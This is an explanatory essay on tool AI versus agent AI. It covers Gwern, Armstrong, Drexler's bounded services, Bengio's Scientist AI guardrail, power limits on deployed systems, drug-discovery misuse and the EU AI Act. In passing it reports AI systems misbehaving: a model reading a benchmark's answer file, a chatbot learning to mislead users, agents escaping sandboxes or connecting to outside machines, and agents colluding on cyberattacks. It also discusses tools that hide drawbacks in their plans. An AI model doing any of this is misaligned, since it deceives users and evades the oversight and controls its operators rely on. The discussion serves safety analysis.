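Suppose 4,000 drivers go from a suburb to a city every morning through one of two towns. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every hundred drivers on it. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other. If the drivers split evenly, everyone takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then the council opens a very short link between the towns, which lets drivers use both narrow roads. An app that shows each driver the quickest route will eventually send everybody that way, and the trip will take 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Nobody can save time by switching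 back, because either old route now takes 85 minutes.

### Why advisers may lose to agents

Gwern, a pseudonymous independent researcher, expects people to replace AI advisers with agents because waiting for a person is slow. Suppose a system takes two hours to prepare a piece of work, and a person takes half an hour to check it and carry it out. Making the system ten times faster cuts the total from 150 minutes to 42, and the person's share of the time rises from 20% to 71%. Even with an instant system, the work would still take 30 minutes. A company therefore gains more from removing the person as the AI improves.

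The person may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of engines, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the engine to check for blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

This argument is strongest in fields like chess and trading, where speed matters and people can measure errors quickly. It is weaker where a rare mistake would do serious harm, because half an hour of checking may be worth the delay. Gwern accepts that law and fear of disasters can slow the change, but expects the pressure for it to continue.

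Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always decline to act, so it can do whatever a tool can and should never perform worse. Gwern adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The comparison counts only performance at the task, so an agent that broke into a database to get a slightly better answer would be rated higher.

Many of the actions on Gwern's list happen inside the computer, such as choosing which parts of the input to concentrate on, how long to calculate and which examples to learn from. Stockfish makes such choices when it searches some branches more deeply than others, and its moves still affect only the board. So a system can benefit a lot from "agency" in Gwern's sense without gaining any ability to affect the outside world. Gwern's argument is stronger for actions that bring in new information, such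 as experiments and web searches. Web access let Claude Opus 4.6 research the BrowseComp questions, but it also let the model find the answer file.

### A tool that recommends making itself an agent

The forum post *Tools want to become agents*, by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, starts with an AI tool that finds the best plan for a given goal. A good plan makes the most of its owner's resources, such as money, energy and influence, and the AI itself may be the most useful of these. Armstrong therefore argues that the best plan for almost any goal will be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This might not be explicit in the plan, which could simply involve people consulting the tool constantly and doing whatever it suggests.

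Suppose a tool estimates that a new business has a 70% chance of succeeding under a hired manager, 80% if the manager consults the tool every week, and 92% if the tool runs the business itself. The tool will rank the last plan first, even if it has no desire to be an agent. It only needs to compare plans that include itself and have a model good enough to predict what it would do. A language model can make this recommendation because it can describe any plan, unlike Google Maps, which only compares routes.

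A commenter objects that a tool told to do one finite thing "and stop" wouldn't create an agent, because an agent wouldn't stop. Armstrong replies that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still include creating an agent. That seems right, but the owner can reject the plan.

Armstrong also suggests that the tool might hide this part of its plan. Whether it would depends on how people score the tool. Say a plan is worth 10 if the owner adopts it. Owners adopt it half the time when they hear about its main drawback and 90% of the time when they don't. A tool that scores the plan by its value if adopted gives it 10 either way, so leaving out the drawback doesn't raise the score. If training instead rewards the tool for what happens after it gives advice, a frank summary scores 5 on average and one that omits the drawback scores 9. Karnofsky's tool is the first kind. A chatbot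 that learns from its users' approval is closer to the second, and the one Williams and colleagues trained did learn to mislead people.

Events since then support Gwern's economic prediction. Tools that act now account for most of the downloads in Stein's data, and companies sell agents for programming, research and office work. Karnofsky's view that the tool should be the default picture of advanced AI has been a poor forecast. This doesn't refute the claim that tools are safer, because turning a tool into an agent doesn't test how safe it was as a tool.

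Armstrong's mechanism has much less support. People added browsers and payment tools to language models because those tools were useful, and the models didn't have to recommend it. Another commenter under the post asked how anyone would stop people from making a tool slightly more of an agent whenever it seemed like a good idea, and that concern fits what happened better than Armstrong's scenario does. But advisers haven't disappeared, since half of the published tools in Stein's data only read information.

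### Many bounded services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, proposed a different structure, Comprehensive AI Services, in the 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. In this structure, general ability comes from a large collection of services rather than from any single system. Each service does a bounded job and then stops.

Suppose a city wants a new hospital. One service drafts designs, another estimates their costs, another checks them against building rules, and another predicts residents' objections. Officials compare the results and choose a design. If no service can do some part of the job, AI-development services gather data, then train and test a new one. The collection can grow to cover any task people want done, including AI research. Omohundro expected dangerous drives to appear through systems rewriting themselves, but progress here could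 become very fast without any system doing that.

Drexler would keep AI services narrow by limiting their reach and time horizon. A service gets a fixed amount of time and computing power for each job, and its objective gives no weight to anything that happens after the work is delivered. It may still know a great deal about the world, which Drexler thinks can make it safer by helping it predict unwanted effects.

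The main objection is that services joined together can behave as one agent. Suppose a shop connects a service that forecasts sales, one that ranks plans, one that buys stock and one that reports the results, which go back to the forecaster every evening. Each service does only one step, but together they form a loop that observes, chooses an action and sees the result. If the owner adjusts the loop each month to raise the year's profit, the loop has a one-year horizon, even though each service finishes in seconds. Plans that secure more credit or better access to suppliers will then tend to rank highly, because they help in later months. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) accordingly analyses agentic systems as interactions between people, AI agents and their surroundings, rather than one program at a time.

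Drexler doesn't deny that people could build such loops. The safety comes from a person or a separate checking service being able to examine what passes from one service to the next and interrupt the loop. How much this helps depends on whether the services fail independently. If one in a hundred of a planner's plans is harmful and an independent checker misses one harmful plan in a hundred, one plan in 10,000 will be harmful and get through. If the checker is a copy of the planner with the same blind spots, as many as one plan in a hundred could be harmful and get through.

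*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, discusses training narrow AI on artificial data from one carefully chosen field. Such a system could be superhuman in that field but have no expert knowledge of hacking or persuasion, so it couldn't escape human control by itself. This is one of the few proposals that rely on the AI having a limited model of the world. But if the narrow systems were agents that tried to preserve themselves, several with complementary skills could collude against their users, or one might find a way to build a more capable version of itself.

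Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes recent incidents in which agents coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks. These incidents are a reason to take collusion seriously, but they don't test Drexler's design, which calls for services that finish one job and keep no goals afterwards.

In practice, companies have built general models first and adapted them to bounded jobs later. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) describes a legal product that combines the company's general model, GPT-6 Astra, with settings, tools and background material for lawyers. Customers get something like one of Drexler's services. But if the planning, checking and purchasing services all run on the same model, a mistake by one is more likely to get past the others.

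### Scientist AI

Gwern thought the idea that a tool might contain its own planner was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a 2020 language model, turned out to be good at playing agents. GPT-3 had learned only to predict text, but people write much of that text in pursuit of goals. Bengio and colleagues see the same danger in any AI that learns by imitating people, so they propose having AI explain what people write instead of imitating it.

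The designers of Scientist AI, a proposed system, say that dangerous agency depends on three things: intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goals. Scientist AI would have as much intelligence as possible, very little ability to act, and no goals. Unlike a chess engine, which knows nothing beyond chess, it would deliberately model the whole world, including people and other AI systems. Instead of ignorance, the designers rely on the system's limited ability to act and on the absence of any objective that depends on what happens after it answers.

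Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe three stages:

1. Software converts the training text into statements about who claimed what, and reserves plain factual statements for things such as measurements, proofs and hypotheses.
2. A neural network called the Predictor learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true, given all the data. It can answer directly or have a second component, the Explainer, suggest intermediate statements, whose probabilities the Predictor also estimates.
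3. Ordinary code, the scaffold, decides whether to release the answer. It uses the Predictor's own estimates of harm as a guardrail.

Suppose half of all used cars have been in a crash. Sellers write "never crashed" in 90% of advertisements for cars that haven't crashed and 60% of those for cars that have. A model that imitates advertisements learns that the phrase appears in 75% of them. The Predictor should treat the phrase as evidence, without adopting the sellers' goal of selling cars, and calculate that a car advertised this way has never crashed with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6.

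The guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it stays silent, and withholds the answer when the natural logarithm of their ratio exceeds a threshold α. With α = 2, it withholds any answer that multiplies the odds by more than about 7.4. It would block an answer that raises the chance of a disaster from 0.1% to 1%, since that multiplies the odds by about 10. But it would allow an answer that raises the chance from 10% to 18%, which only about doubles the odds, even though this adds 8 percentage points of risk rather than 0.9. Designers would therefore need a much lower threshold, or an extra rule, for situations that are already dangerous.

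### Predictions that change what they predict

One objection is that predictions influence the world, so a system that only predicts can still steer events. Suppose the Predictor publishes the chance that a bank will fail this month. If it publishes 5%, savers stay calm and the true chance is 5%. If it publishes 99%, savers withdraw their money and the true chance becomes 99%. Both predictions are accurate. Under squared-error scoring, a correct forecast of *p* has an average error of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.0475 for the first and 0.0099 for the second. A system trained on errors measured after publication would therefore score better by publishing 99%, which would make the bank almost certain to fail.

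Bengio and colleagues propose a rule called *consequence invariance*, under which training may never reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of what happened when people used its answers. Training uses a fixed set of data, so causing a bank to fail, for example, can't improve the Predictor's training score. The Predictor may still estimate what would happen if each possible forecast were published. When more than one forecast would come true if published, the scaffold chooses between them by written criteria that people can inspect.

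This addresses the incentive but not the influence. Something still has to determine which of the two bank forecasts to publish. That decision moves from the neural network to code that people wrote, which is an improvement because they can read the code.

The rule also has to cover the organisation that trains the system. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, an outer loop that copied successful learners brought back an incentive that each learner's training was supposed to hide. A company that trained a new Predictor every year and kept the version its customers liked best would create the same kind of loop. Bengio and colleagues forbid such selection, so a developer would have to avoid a common business practice.

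Their main theorem is that the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most *C* × *R*. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some over others, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

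Nobody has measured either number for a real system. The argument for a tiny *R* is that serious harm would require many false safety judgements that fit together. If a plan needed 30 of them and each had an independent 10% chance, the probability of all 30 occurring would be 10^−30. But the errors might not be independent, because one hidden goal inside the network could produce all 30. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a goal would either show up in the Explainer's statements or cause a pattern of errors that training penalises. They concede that a network could contain beliefs that never appear in its statements.

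The theorem also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the Predictor, according to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). LawZero is the non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025 to develop the system.

The last exclusion matters because the plan includes agents. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a scaffold that receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions such as installing a software patch, while the Predictor forecasts the consequences. The combination is an agent, and its safety depends on whether the guardrail recognises harm and can block every action. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio also hopes to use Scientist AI as a basis for designing safe agents. Gwern's prediction that people will want systems that act therefore applies to LawZero too.

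In 2026, LawZero gained substantial funding but little evidence that its design works. NVIDIA donated computing resources in July, and Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars in September (LawZero, 2026). Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reported that LawZero had about 40 staff and had not settled on a product, though its immediate aim was to build a guardrail for other companies' models. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that the first working products are due in 2027. The July paper states what the software that converts the training text must achieve but gives no finished method for achieving it. LawZero has so far only proposed experiments to test the theorem's assumptions.

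### Limiting the power people grant

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think people can limit an AI system's reach when they deploy it, without a special design. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. Capability may keep growing, but a system gets power largely because people give it accounts, money and permission to act.

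Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without approving its every action. They point to methods engineers already use for other machines and software, such as audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and giving each program only the access its job requires. They also expect businesses to want such limits, because a poorly controlled system makes too many expensive mistakes. In their view, a system will have to prove reliable at less important decisions before anyone lets it make important ones.

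Self-driving cars fit this account quite well. Waymo expanded city by city as its safety record grew, while its rival Cruise lost its California permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Evidence from language models supports it too. When Hong and colleagues used ordinary code to restrict agents, the agents completed at least as many tasks as before.

The best reply is that a system can have more power than people meant to give it. Nobody gave ROME permission to connect to an outside computer, but being able to run programs let it do so. ROME was also still in training, so restrictions that begin at deployment would have come too late. Claude Mythos 5 also often went outside Anthropic's weakened sandbox. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that these were failures of access control, which engineers know how to improve. OpenAI's decision to disconnect training from the live internet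 is one such improvement. But engineers must find the gaps before the system does, which gets harder as systems get better at finding security flaws.

A good record on unimportant tasks is also limited evidence that a system will be reliable on important ones. To be 95% confident that a system fails in fewer than one task in 100,000, a company would need about 300,000 tasks in a row without a failure. Even then, the result holds only if the important tasks resemble the earlier ones. A model that can tell a test from real work, or a small payment from a large one, might behave differently on the important tasks. The company can deal with this by capping the damage any one task can do, but a low cap also rules out many of the jobs it wants an agent to do.

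### A tool that is dangerous in the wrong hands

All these proposals mainly concern what an AI might do on its own. A narrow program that cannot act can still cause harm through its user, as Fabio Urbina and colleagues showed in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). They worked at a small American company whose software suggests new molecules that might become medicines and normally avoids those it predicts will be poisonous.

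A Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons had asked the company how people might misuse such technology. As an experiment, the team had the software seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. In less than six hours, it listed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons. The team made none of the molecules, and most of the list consisted of untested predictions. Producing one would take skill, equipment and government-controlled ingredients.

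The software was almost as narrow as a chess engine. It chose among molecules, had no model of people or computers, and gained nothing from its results. It also did exactly what its users asked. But unlike a winning chess move, a molecule has uses outside the program and can help someone who wants to hurt people.

Leaving action to people, as Karnofsky proposed, gives no protection against a person who intends harm. An honest Predictor could also give a poisoner an accurate answer, unless its guardrail detected the purpose of the question. Measures against this kind of harm have to restrict who can use a program, what they can ask of it, or what they can buy afterwards.

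### "Narrow procedural task" in European law

The European Union's AI Act gives narrowness a legal effect. The Act lists sensitive areas such as hiring, education, credit, policing and migration, and treats most AI systems for the listed uses in those areas as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. To qualify, its intended purpose must meet at least one of four conditions:

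- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The Act's introduction gives examples of narrow procedural tasks, such as sorting incoming documents into categories and detecting duplicate applications. A system that profiles people counts as high-risk even if it meets the conditions for exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate somebody, for instance by predicting their health, reliability or performance at work. A program that files job applications by date could qualify for the exemption, unlike one that ranks the applicants by likely performance.

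Providers make this judgement themselves, but they must write down their reasons before selling the system and show them to the authorities on request. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed dropping the requirement that providers register exempt systems in a public database, but the Council, which represents the member states, wanted to keep it.

The 2026 amendments kept the exemption but postponed the high-risk rules it exempts systems from. Those rules will now apply to the listed areas from December 2027 instead of August 2026. Until then, a provider gains little in practice from qualifying for the exemption.

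Nothing in Article 6(3) excludes agents. Suppose an employer uses an agent to find duplicate job applications. The agent opens each file, compares it with the others and moves any copies to a separate folder. This task is one of the Act's examples, and the agent does not evaluate any applicants. It could therefore qualify for the exemption even if it worked by writing and running programs on a computer that also stored the company's passwords.

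The four conditions cover a system's purpose but not its access. A regulator could still object that an agent with so much access poses a significant risk, and the opening words of Article 6(3) support that reading. But the article then applies the exemption where any one of the conditions is met, so a provider could argue that a narrow purpose is enough. The same agent would be much safer if it were confined to one folder, with no network connection and no ability to run programs, but its intended purpose would be the same.
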